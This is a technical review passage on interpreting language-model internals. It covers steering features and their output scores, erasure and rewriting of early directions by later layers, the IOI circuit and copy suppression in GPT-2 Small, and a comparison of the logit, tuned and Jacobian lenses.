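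In the early examples, the token lists closely resemble the text that activates the features. A feature in layer 1 is active on "cleared" and "clearing", and its list begins "cleared", "cle", "clearing", "clearance". A feature in layer 0 is active on the letters "in" at the end of "elastin", and its list has "inning", "inb" and "IN" near the top. These lists are easy to read because they reflect spelling, which the model has at the start and does not need to compute.

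### The "primary" feature

Feature 9508 in layer 8 is one such direction. The top five tokens on its list are all variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.82, so the token that activated it most was on the list in about four out of five texts. Its output score, which measures the effect of steering with it, is only $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

The researchers steered the feature while the model continued "She saw a". The model wrote about a woman in black clothes at low strength and a teacher "responsible for teaching her son" at medium strength. At high strength it mostly repeated "school", with "education" once and "primary school" twice. Arad and colleagues say this last text reads as if the previous word had been "primary".

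This explanation fits the arithmetic above. Steering adds something like the embedding of "primary" to a position where the model has read another word. Through the residual connection, this raises the logit of "primary", as the projection shows. But the later layers respond as they would after reading "primary", which is usually followed by "school". Steering an output feature, by contrast, can produce the top token on its list. One such feature in layer 22, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, has "hair" at the top of its list, and steering it produced text about a girl with "her hair a mess".

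Features that score high on both measures suggest that "primary" is not an isolated case. Arad and colleagues give five examples from Gemma-2 2B:

| Layer | Top of the list | Word that steering produced | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have, has | been | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 13 | entered, enter | into | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 17 | long | term | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 18 | contact | lenses | 0.87 | 0.22 |
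| 20 | missions | statement | 0.87 | 0.30 |

In each case, steering produced a word that often follows the top token. Across a larger set, the researchers found that features with high input scores, whatever their output scores, tended to produce words that often occur with the top token in ordinary text. The last three features in the table are in the second half of the network, so even in late layers, a feature's token list may not contain the words it promotes.

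### What a low output score can miss

The table also shows a weakness in the output score. "Lenses" counts toward the score of the "contact" feature because it is among that feature's top 20 tokens, as do the other four words for their features. The "primary" feature has a similar effect, but its tiny score suggests that "school" is missing from its list. Therefore, two features that work alike can fall into different classes because of one entry near the bottom of a ranking.

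With a vocabulary of 256,000, a token at rank 100 has a rank factor of 0.9996, so the score is close to the change in the probability of a single listed token. If steering raises "school" to a probability of 0.9 but leaves the highest-ranked form of "primary" at 0.000005, the score can be no higher than 0.000005, which is about what a feature with no effect would get. A low score therefore shows only that the feature did not make a listed token likely, and the feature may still have had other effects. The medium-strength text about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues label as having no steering effect, may be an example, although one sampled sentence is not enough to tell.

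The score also measures only the next token after one prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature's activation raised to ten times that of the strongest feature. A feature that matters only in legal text, or that influences a word several positions later, may score near zero on this test. Such a large activation may also push the later layers outside the range they normally handle, so a high score does not prove that the feature promotes the same tokens at its usual strength.

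The score works well for its intended purpose, choosing features to steer with. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many listed tokens each text contained. Texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from depth, since late-layer features alone averaged about 0.8. The result is also somewhat circular, because the filter and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

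AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model judges whether the text expresses a given concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. On Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's earlier published results, but the gains over its own unfiltered runs are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Both layers are near or beyond the middle of a 42-layer model, so the test provides little evidence about early features.

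### Descriptions based on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues study a related problem, how to label features automatically. The usual method gives a language model the texts that activate a feature most and asks for a description. They added two methods based on the feature's effect on the output. VocabProj gives the language model the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the direct projection. TokenChange runs the model being studied on 32 random passages with the feature held at a high activation, and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average. Because the later layers respond to the change, TokenChange measures a total effect, though only for strong activations. Its tokens are also not chosen in advance, so in principle it could find "school" for the "primary" feature.

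The researchers tested every description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers generated three sets of texts, one while steering with the feature and two while steering with random features. A judge then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

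Descriptions from activating texts generally did best on the input test, and those based on outputs usually did better on the output test. Combining all three sources beat most single methods on both tests. VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers and improved with depth, the same trend Arad and colleagues found with their output score.

Intervention had a modest advantage when results were averaged over layers. For features from Llama-3.1 8B's MLP outputs, TokenChange passed the output test 53.1% of the time, compared with 48.2% for VocabProj and 49.6% for activating texts, each with an error of about 3 points. For residual-stream features in GPT-2 Small, all three methods scored between 42% and 45%. These averages combine early layers, where projection does worst, with late layers, where it should be most accurate, so they do not measure how much intervention helps for early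 features.

A description based only on a feature's inputs or only on its outputs can also be correct but incomplete. One feature in the study is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The researchers compared the activating-text and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features, counting only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and covered different aspects that made sense together in 23%. In another 23%, the projection gave a broader version of the same concept. In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

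## How later layers erase, move and rewrite an early direction

Steering the "primary" feature in Gemma-2 produced "school" because the later layers responded to the added vector. They can respond in several ways. A later component may write the negative of the early direction, so that little of it reaches the unembedding. The direction may determine which earlier position an attention head copies from. An MLP may detect the direction and write a different one. The direct projection is the same in all these cases. Researchers have traced these responses step by step mostly in small, older models, and the evidence from recent large ones is coarser.

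### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues (2021) speculated that some transformer components manage memory by clearing what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. This could be useful because a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions, so clearing old output frees space. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a head whose output later heads clear, and described it in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023, revised 2024). They studied GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Neel Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code, with separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

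To follow a component's output $b$ through the network, they measured how much of it is present in a later vector $a$, using the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a head writes $b = (2, 0)$ and the stream is then $(2, 5)$. The ratio is 1, so the head's output is fully present. If a later head adds $(-1.8, 1)$, the stream becomes $(0.2, 6)$ and the ratio falls to 0.1. Comparing the two heads' outputs directly gives a ratio of −0.9, which means the later head removed 90% of what the earlier one wrote.

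The clearest case, measured on 300 random samples of training text, was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2, counting from zero). The median ratio between the stream and L0H2's output was about 1 once the head had written, and it stayed close to 1 through the MLP in layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 had written. Six of those eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes subtracted more than L0H2 had added.

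Two components can write opposite vectors without either responding to the other, for example if both respond to the same token. To test whether the six heads respond to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream only where those heads compute their values, the vectors a head copies from the positions it attends to. They left the input to the heads' attention weights unchanged. This raised the ratio after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91, so the six heads read L0H2's output and write its negative. In the same run, the ratio fell in later layers, which suggests that later components also erase L0H2's output.

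The six heads may be able to do this whichever tokens they attend to. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if L0H2 writes nearly the same vector at every position, any weighted average of those vectors is nearly that vector too. A fixed linear map can then negate it.

Erasure shows up in direct logit attribution (DLA) as contributions of opposite sign. For 30 samples of training text, the researchers took the model's top two predictions at every position and calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the difference between their logits. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702 and a best-fit slope of −0.613, so for each logit that DLA attributed to L0H2, the six heads removed about 0.61 on average. This is less than the projection ratio of 90.7%, but the two figures need not agree, because the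 logit difference depends on a single direction in L0H2's output, while the projection ratio uses the whole vector.

Ordinary DLA scores would barely have revealed the cancellation. In the August 2023 forum post that first described the study, the correlation was only −0.159 when the researchers scored the whole output of the six heads, which presumably do much else. They found the strong correlation only after isolating the part of that output that depends on L0H2, which required them to know already which head to remove.

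### A constant contribution that other heads cancel

The researchers then built examples in which DLA would mislead a reader. They looked for tokens whose rows in the unembedding line up with L0H2's output, and wrote a prompt for each that makes the token a natural next word. In all four cases the model ranked it first:

| Prompt | Top token | Second token | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
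| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| class MyClass: (new line) def | `__` | get | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a sizeable DLA value for each prediction, but this value hardly changed when the researchers gave the head the input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length. In the same test, the values for the four other heads with the highest DLA on each prompt changed a great deal. This suggests that L0H2's DLA value does not come from recognizing, say, that "top" calls for "bottom".

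L0H2 has a direct effect on these predictions in the usual sense of the term, which holds every later component fixed, including the six erasing heads. Under that condition, and with the normalization scale frozen, removing L0H2 would lower the margin of "bottom" over "top" by exactly the DLA value. Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that L0H2 does not directly contribute is therefore too strong if "direct" has this meaning. The direct effect is about the same on every text, and other heads cancel most of it.

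Suppose L0H2 always adds 1 to the margin of "bottom" over "top", and the erasing heads always subtract 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the same whether the text is about cupboards or taxes, so it cannot explain why the model chose "bottom" for the cupboard. L0H2's direct effect also depends on the baseline. It is 1 when compared with a vector of zeros, but close to 0 when compared with the head's own output on an unrelated text.

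The replacement test therefore supports the narrower claim that L0H2 does not use the words of the prompt to promote these tokens. The head could still use the words' positions, since the replacement texts had the same number of tokens and, according to the forum post, L0H2 resembles a head that records position. The test also doesn't detect erasure, because the result would be the same if the head added a constant that nothing erased. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and the experiment on the values.

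None of these experiments measures how the logits change when L0H2 is removed from the whole model, so its total effect is unknown and may be large. L0H2's output stays in the residual stream from layer 0 until layer 2, and Janiak and colleagues define erasure as a sequence in which other components read the output before a later one removes it. They did not identify the components that read it. Such a direction could strongly affect the model's output through those components and still have almost no net effect along the residual connection.

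They also stress that they studied one head in one small model. They recommend testing a component on prompts with different correct answers, because a constant push toward "bottom" helps on some prompts and hurts on others, which is visible in the average. They recommend using activation patching alongside DLA.

### Evidence of erasure in larger models

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found erasure in late layers, in models up to Llama-7B. They count one component as erasing another only if there is a causal link between them, which excludes components that oppose each other only because both respond to a third.

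Researchers replaced the output of a head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M, a small research model, with the head's output on unrelated text. In the cases where the last MLP compensated most, the neuron that contributed most to the compensation had usually been suppressing the correct token, and it did so less after the replacement. In Llama-7B, they examined only the cases where a head mattered most. In over 40% of these, a single neuron out of 11,008 could offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

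Erasure in Pythia-160M depends on the prompt much more than erasure in GELU-4L does. No neuron in Pythia-160M's last layer was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. The study shows that erasure also occurs in ordinary models, but it provides little evidence about directions from early layers, because the erased heads were in late layers, with little between them and the output.

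The evidence for early layers in large models comes from averages. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems and compared what each layer writes with the stream it reads. A negative cosine similarity between the two vectors means that the layer, on balance, subtracts from what is already there. The similarity was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while after it, and then largely negative until around the middle of the network, where it turned positive. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By their measure, the change to positive values came between 56% and 75% of the way through the network in 35 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

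Both papers describe the negative phase as erasing features, but a negative cosine doesn't identify what a layer removes. If the stream is $(10, 1)$ and a layer writes $(-1, 0)$, the cosine is strongly negative, although the second number, which could represent the early feature of interest, is unchanged. Csordás and colleagues also caution that features probably overlap in the stream, and that if a layer erases one feature while writing another, the measure misses the new one. A cosine also doesn't show that the later layer responded to the earlier one, which the GELU-4L experiment did show.

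By contrast, a study of weights suggests that removal comes late. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the input and output weights of every MLP neuron in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2. A neuron adds more of what it detects when these weights are similar and removes it when they are roughly opposite. The median similarity was positive in the early-middle layers of all 12 models and negative in the last layers.

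The two results need not contradict each other. Csordás and colleagues measured whole layers, including attention, on real prompts, whereas a neuron's weights don't show how often or how strongly it is active. In these models a neuron's activation can also be negative, which reverses what it writes. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B whose weights suggest that it removes "again", but it adds to "again" in some contexts where that is a plausible next word. We can't tell from either kind of average whether a particular early direction survives.

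The weights give some reason for caution in applying findings from older models to current ones. According to Gerstner and Schütze, earlier work on GPT-2 found the removing neurons mostly in early layers, and work on OPT found early neurons that detect a token and then suppress it. Neurons in both models have a single set of input weights, while current models mostly use gated neurons, which have two.

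Some newer designs would change how later layers erase early outputs. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) addresses the problem that layer 30 can use the output of layer 3 only if it survives every update in between. Its model keeps the output of each attention part and each MLP separately, and every later part reads a weighted mixture of them. A later layer could then ignore an early output by giving it a low weight, without any component having to cancel it by writing its negative.

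### How an early direction acts through attention

An early direction can also influence a prediction without itself reaching the output, by changing what a later head copies. A head at position $i$ gives each earlier position $j$ a score:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized residual states at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If an early component adds $c$ to $x_i$, the score for position $j$ changes by $c^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, ignoring the change in normalization. The unembedding $W_U$ doesn't appear in this expression, so a direction can strongly affect where a head attends even if $W_U c$ is zero for every token.

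Suppose a late head copies names, raising each name's logit by 5 times its attention weight on that name. If it attends equally to "Mary" and "John", it favors neither. If an early component then lowers the attention score for "John" by 2, the weights become 0.88 for "Mary" and 0.12 for "John", and the head favors "Mary" by 3.8 logits. Direct logit attribution credits all 3.8 to the late head and none to the early component.

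Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a mechanism much like this in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits. The researchers traced most of this behavior to 26 attention heads, which work in sequence:

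1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write information about where it occurred. Induction heads write similar information by another route. Previous-token heads have already recorded, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it, and the induction heads attend to that word.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" (the S stands for the subject of the clause) and copy this information to the end of the sentence.
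3. Name-mover heads, also at the final "to", use it to attend less to "John". They give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output.

Only five heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the choice of name: three name movers in layers 9 and 10, and two heads in layers 10 and 11 that push against the correct answer. The researchers measured this with path patching, which changes a component's output along selected routes only. Their version held the other heads fixed but let MLPs respond, so the earlier heads contributed little without the name movers, even through the MLPs. The earlier heads still had a large influence. Altering the output of the four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 could make the model prefer the wrong name by almost as much as it had preferred the right one.

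To test whether the S-inhibition heads write the name to avoid or the position to avoid, the researchers took the heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. Swapping the first two names, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same.

| Position signal | Name signal | Average margin of the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
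| Original | Random name | 2.45 |
| Original | Reversed | 1.77 |
| Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Random name | −1.96 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues traced this signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the positions in those heads' outputs produced at least 88% of the drop caused by altering the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

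The vocabulary has no token for "the place where this name first occurred", so a ranked list of tokens can't express most of what these early heads contribute. The list might still contain other tokens that look meaningful but mislead the reader. For example, the S-inhibition heads carry some information about the name "John". If "John" ranked near the top of their projection, a reader would probably conclude that the heads promote "John", although they make the model write "Mary".

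The researchers found this circuit by studying a single sentence pattern in a model from 2019, and they left some steps unexplained, such as how the induction heads produce a position signal. Measurements on recent models are less detailed but suggest that attention moves a lot of information in the first half of the network. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measured how much this changed the computation at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network made almost no difference, apart from a few at the very top.

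In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the residual state of one prompt token with an average state, which removes what is specific to that token. This changed the answer to an arithmetic question when done in the first half of the network, but hardly at all when done later. By the middle, attention heads had evidently copied the information needed for the answer to other positions. Hu and colleagues found a similar decline in Qwen-2.5. A direction written at an earlier token can therefore affect the answer only through attention, a path the direct projection does not include. In these models, this mostly has to happen within the first half of the layers.

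### How the first layers rewrite the embedding

The earliest direction in the residual stream is the token's embedding, which GPT-2 Small hardly uses after the first layer. Researchers studying circuits in this model repeatedly found that later heads depended on the first MLP's output where one would expect them to read the embedding. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that removing any single MLP except the first did little harm to the model's choice of name.

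In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) define a token's effective embedding as what the first MLP writes when attention is switched off and it receives only the token's own embedding. Like the original embedding, it depends only on the token. To test whether the model still needed the original embedding after the first MLP, they subtracted it from the residual stream at that point. On 3,000 documents, the model's average prediction error fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

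Vocabulary projections from early layers often list the current token and its spelling variants. For the embedding, such a list describes exactly the contribution that the experiment removes, yet the model works as well as before. The embedding contributes only through the attention heads and MLP of the first layer. One plausible reason for the small improvement is that the direct path raises the logit of the current token, which is seldom the next one.

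The result is an average over all text, so the direct path could still matter for particular tokens. It also comes from a model with a shared matrix, and the first MLP may do less rewriting in models with separate ones. Later layers continue the rewriting. McDougall and colleagues took positions to which a head in layer 10 attends strongly and reduced what it reads there to the effective embedding. The median attention weight fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. It fell by 0.06 when they instead used a state from just before layer 10, computed with each token attending only to itself and the start of the text. Some of what the head uses therefore comes from processing the same token in the layers between the first MLP and layer 10.

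*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports a similar result in much smaller models, two-layer transformers that sort lists. The researchers removed the first attention layer's output from the stream immediately after the first MLP had read it, so that it could act only through that MLP. They describe the direct path around the MLP as redundant, but some models failed without it, including five trained models, four of them with the largest vocabulary mentioned, 1,024 tokens. In two of these, the second attention layer also uses parts of the stream other than the MLP's output. Whether a direct path matters can thus differ between models trained on the same task.

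### How one neuron turns a direction into a different token

Rewriting can depend on a single neuron. If the neuron's input and output weights differ, a direction that activates it can promote a token unrelated to the direction's own vocabulary projection.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) demonstrates this with a neuron in layer 10 whose output weights project to "around". The researchers added a vector to the stream at layer 8 that pointed along the neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" moved from rank 1,116 to rank 32 in the model's predictions. When they ablated the neuron, the same vector moved "around" only from rank 981 to 869, so about 90% of the improvement in rank had passed through that neuron. The average over the twelve neurons tested was 86%.

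The remaining change of 112 ranks includes the vector's direct effect and every other path, so the direct projection can account for only a small part of what the vector did. However, the researchers chose the vector to drive this neuron as strongly as possible. When they estimated the direction from the neuron's activations instead of taking it from the weights, the share that passed through the neuron averaged 55%. A direction that the model itself writes will usually affect many neurons at once, each less strongly.

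The weights of current models suggest that milder rewriting is common. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gerstner and Schütze found that about a quarter of all neurons write a direction similar to one they detect, and up to half do so in layers 7 to 11. Most of these neurons add to what they detect rather than remove it. But their output weights almost never match their input weights exactly, so they also add something new. For example, Gerstner and Schütze suggest, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin". The token list for an early "Ireland" feature will show "Ireland" but may leave out "Dublin", even if neurons like this one make "Dublin" the feature's main effect. They have not yet tested by ablation whether the neurons play this role.

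### How a later head suppresses a predicted token

Later layers sometimes respond to the promotion of a token, which is what the projection measures. McDougall and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7), one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score in the circuit above. On ordinary text, its main role is to lower the score of tokens that the model is about to repeat, which they call copy suppression.

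In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components promote "love", which has just occurred. L10H7 reads this prediction from the residual stream at "and", which makes it attend to the earlier "love". It then lowers the logit for "love", leaving more probability for "war". The prediction determines only where L10H7 attends, and what the head writes depends on the token it finds there. The erasing heads in GELU-4L instead copy the earlier component's output with the sign reversed.

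The effect of an early direction that promotes "love" therefore depends on the rest of the text. Suppose the direction adds 2 to the logit of "love". If "love" has already occurred, L10H7 responds by subtracting 0.5, so the total effect is 1.5. If it has not, L10H7 has no earlier "love" to attend to, and the total effect is 2. The direct projection ranks "love" equally high in both cases.

McDougall and colleagues supported this account with evidence from the head's weights and behavior. They calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to the effective embedding of a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also tested where the head attends, using a token's unembedding row to represent a prediction of that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head gave its highest score to the same token. Finally, they removed everything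 L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output moved from the original. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on prediction error, but only 45% if increases and decreases on individual tokens are not allowed to cancel. The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the repeated one. In 42% of the cases examined, the repeated token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" where the text had "prisons". If a direction promotes several spellings of a word, the head can therefore suppress all of them.

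Why the head exists is unclear. One suggestion is that it counteracts the matrix shared by the embedding and unembedding, which makes each embedding promote its own token. This can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models with separate matrices.

Most of L10H7's effect on prediction error travels along the direct path, so DLA describes this head fairly well. It describes the earlier components less well because L10H7 changes its output in response to theirs. The part of their output that L10H7 reads is only partly visible in a token list. When the researchers restricted what the head reads from the current position to the unembedding directions of the tokens in the text, only 25% of its effect remained, or 61% after an adjustment. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers cause L10H7 to attend to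 "Mary". Slightly less than half of this influence comes from the part of their output that points along the unembedding row for "Mary". The rest comes from the part orthogonal to that row, which adds nothing to the score of "Mary" in a direct projection.

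## Lenses that account for the later layers

A direct projection treats an early vector as though it reached the unembedding unchanged. Two newer lenses first multiply the vector by a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers. Researchers train the tuned lens's matrix to predict the model's output. They calculate the Jacobian lens (J-lens) matrix from the derivatives of the later layers, averaged over many texts. The two lenses differ most in early layers, where direct projection is also least reliable.

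### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, to correct two faults of the logit lens. If the later layers add something similar on every text, leaving it out gives the unembedding a vector unlike any it normally receives. A concept may also lie along different directions at different depths. The tuned lens therefore adds a constant vector $b_\ell$, which replaces the average output of the later layers, and a matrix $A_\ell$, which translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer:

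$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The unembedding stays as it is in the model. Training on ordinary text adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}}\big)\right]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. Training starts from the logit lens, with $A_\ell$ set to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ to zero, and takes 250 steps.

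Belrose and colleagues tested whether representations change with depth by comparing the covariance matrices of the residual stream at different layers of Pythia 12B, a 2023 research model. A covariance matrix records how each pair of dimensions varies together over many texts. Two dimensions with extreme values, which first appear in layer 4, dominated the comparison. After the researchers excluded these, the similarity between two layers fell steadily as the distance between them grew. New information from later layers also changes the covariance, so this drift does not prove that concepts move to new directions. The researchers also applied the lens trained for one layer to another. Prediction error usually rose only a little for neighboring layers, and it tended to rise more when the layers' covariances were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78).

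The tuned lens also greatly reduces the logit lens's bias toward certain vocabulary items. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differ from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. For comparison, the same measure is 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the current input token first in more than half of the layers. The token lists of early SAE features show a similar pattern.

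### What the tuned lens learns

A lens can predict the output well from information that the later layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues tested for this using causal basis extraction. They searched for the direction whose removal most changes the tuned lens's output, where removing a direction means setting the residual stream's component along it to its average. They repeated the search, each time considering only directions at right angles to those already found. They then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream and measured how much the model's output changed.

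At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens's output and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens's output and a small effect on the model's. This compares only the size of the two effects, so a direction could affect both outputs equally while making the lens predict "church" and the model predict "school".

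A second test, on Pythia 160M, compared which tokens changed in the lens's predictions and in the model's. The researchers replaced the part of the stream along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. The two sets of changes were more similar in later layers than in early ones, and at every layer they matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The evidence that the tuned lens reflects causal effects is therefore weakest for early directions.

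The training objective does not guarantee this. Suppose the residual stream of the two-token model has a third number, which neither the later block nor the unembedding reads, and the early layers always write the same value to the first and third numbers. The final score of B is twice the first number, so it is also twice the third, and a lens could use either number and reach the same training loss. A lens that relied on the third number would score the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ as +2 for B, although removing that direction would not change the model's output.

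*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens in July 2026, gives an example in which the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red" at successive depths. On the same prompt, the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. It has learned to predict the answer from early clues, and these predictions push concepts such as "Mars" down its list. Someone using the tuned lens to find out what an early direction does could mistake the lens's inference for the model's.

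### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens replaces training with a calculation. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual state after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$. A small change to it alters the final state at the same position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. The matrix of derivatives describes these changes, and the J-lens uses its average:

$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

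$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The bar in $\bar J_\ell$ distinguishes this matrix, which covers all the later layers, from $J_k$, the Jacobian of a single block in the path expansion. For $t' = t$, the derivative is the product $(I+J_n)\cdots(I+J_1)$, which includes every path at that position. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each to keep a direction's general effects and remove those specific to one prompt. Setting $\bar J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens.

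In the two-token example, the later block adds $(-0.9x_1,\ 2x_1)$, so

$$\bar J = I + \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar J \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens gives +0.1 for A and +2 for B, which is the early component's total effect. The direct projection gave +1 for A and 0 for B. With two identical blocks, the J-lens matrix is the square of the one-block matrix and gives +0.01 for A and +2.2 for B, which is again the correct total.

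The result is exact because the block is linear and behaves the same way on every prompt. Suppose instead that the block adds $2x_1$ to B in half of all contexts and subtracts it in the other half. These effects average to zero, so the J-lens gives $(0.1, 0)$ and shows no effect on B, although the component always changes B's score by 2.

The same matrix can correct the token list of a fixed direction. Ranking tokens by $W_U \bar J_\ell\, d$ estimates which logits would rise most, on average, if the model added a little more of the direction $d$. In principle, this could place "school" on the list of the "primary" feature. Because the average includes later positions, the list could also show how a feature on "Sunday" affects predictions several words later. The derivative suits this use because adding a little of a direction is a small change. The J-lens usually applies the matrix to a whole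 residual state, which extends the approximation beyond small changes.

Gurnee and colleagues take derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in their study, because including the last layer sometimes produced more meaningless tokens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the published code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, which have unusual statistics.

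### Three lenses compared

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts that require the model to work out a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the concept is "spider". The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the unstated concept | Best | Second | Worst |
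| Changing the answer by swapping concepts | Best | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| Change in output after removing the concept's direction, multi-step facts | About twice the others | About half | About half |
| Predicting the model's next token | Worst | Second in most layers | Best |

The listing test used six kinds of prompt and measured the concept's best rank at any layer. The J-lens beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and associations, and substantially on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. The tuned lens found almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the researchers read it at a period or a line break and the next token gives little information about the concept. Since a lens can succeed on this test using only a late layer, the scores are weak evidence of how well any lens reads early layers.

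For the removal test, the researchers deleted the component of the residual state along each lens's vector for the concept. (The J-lens vectors are the rows of $W_U \bar J_\ell$, one for each token.) The larger effect of the J-lens vectors is partly expected, because by definition they point in directions to which the output is sensitive on average.

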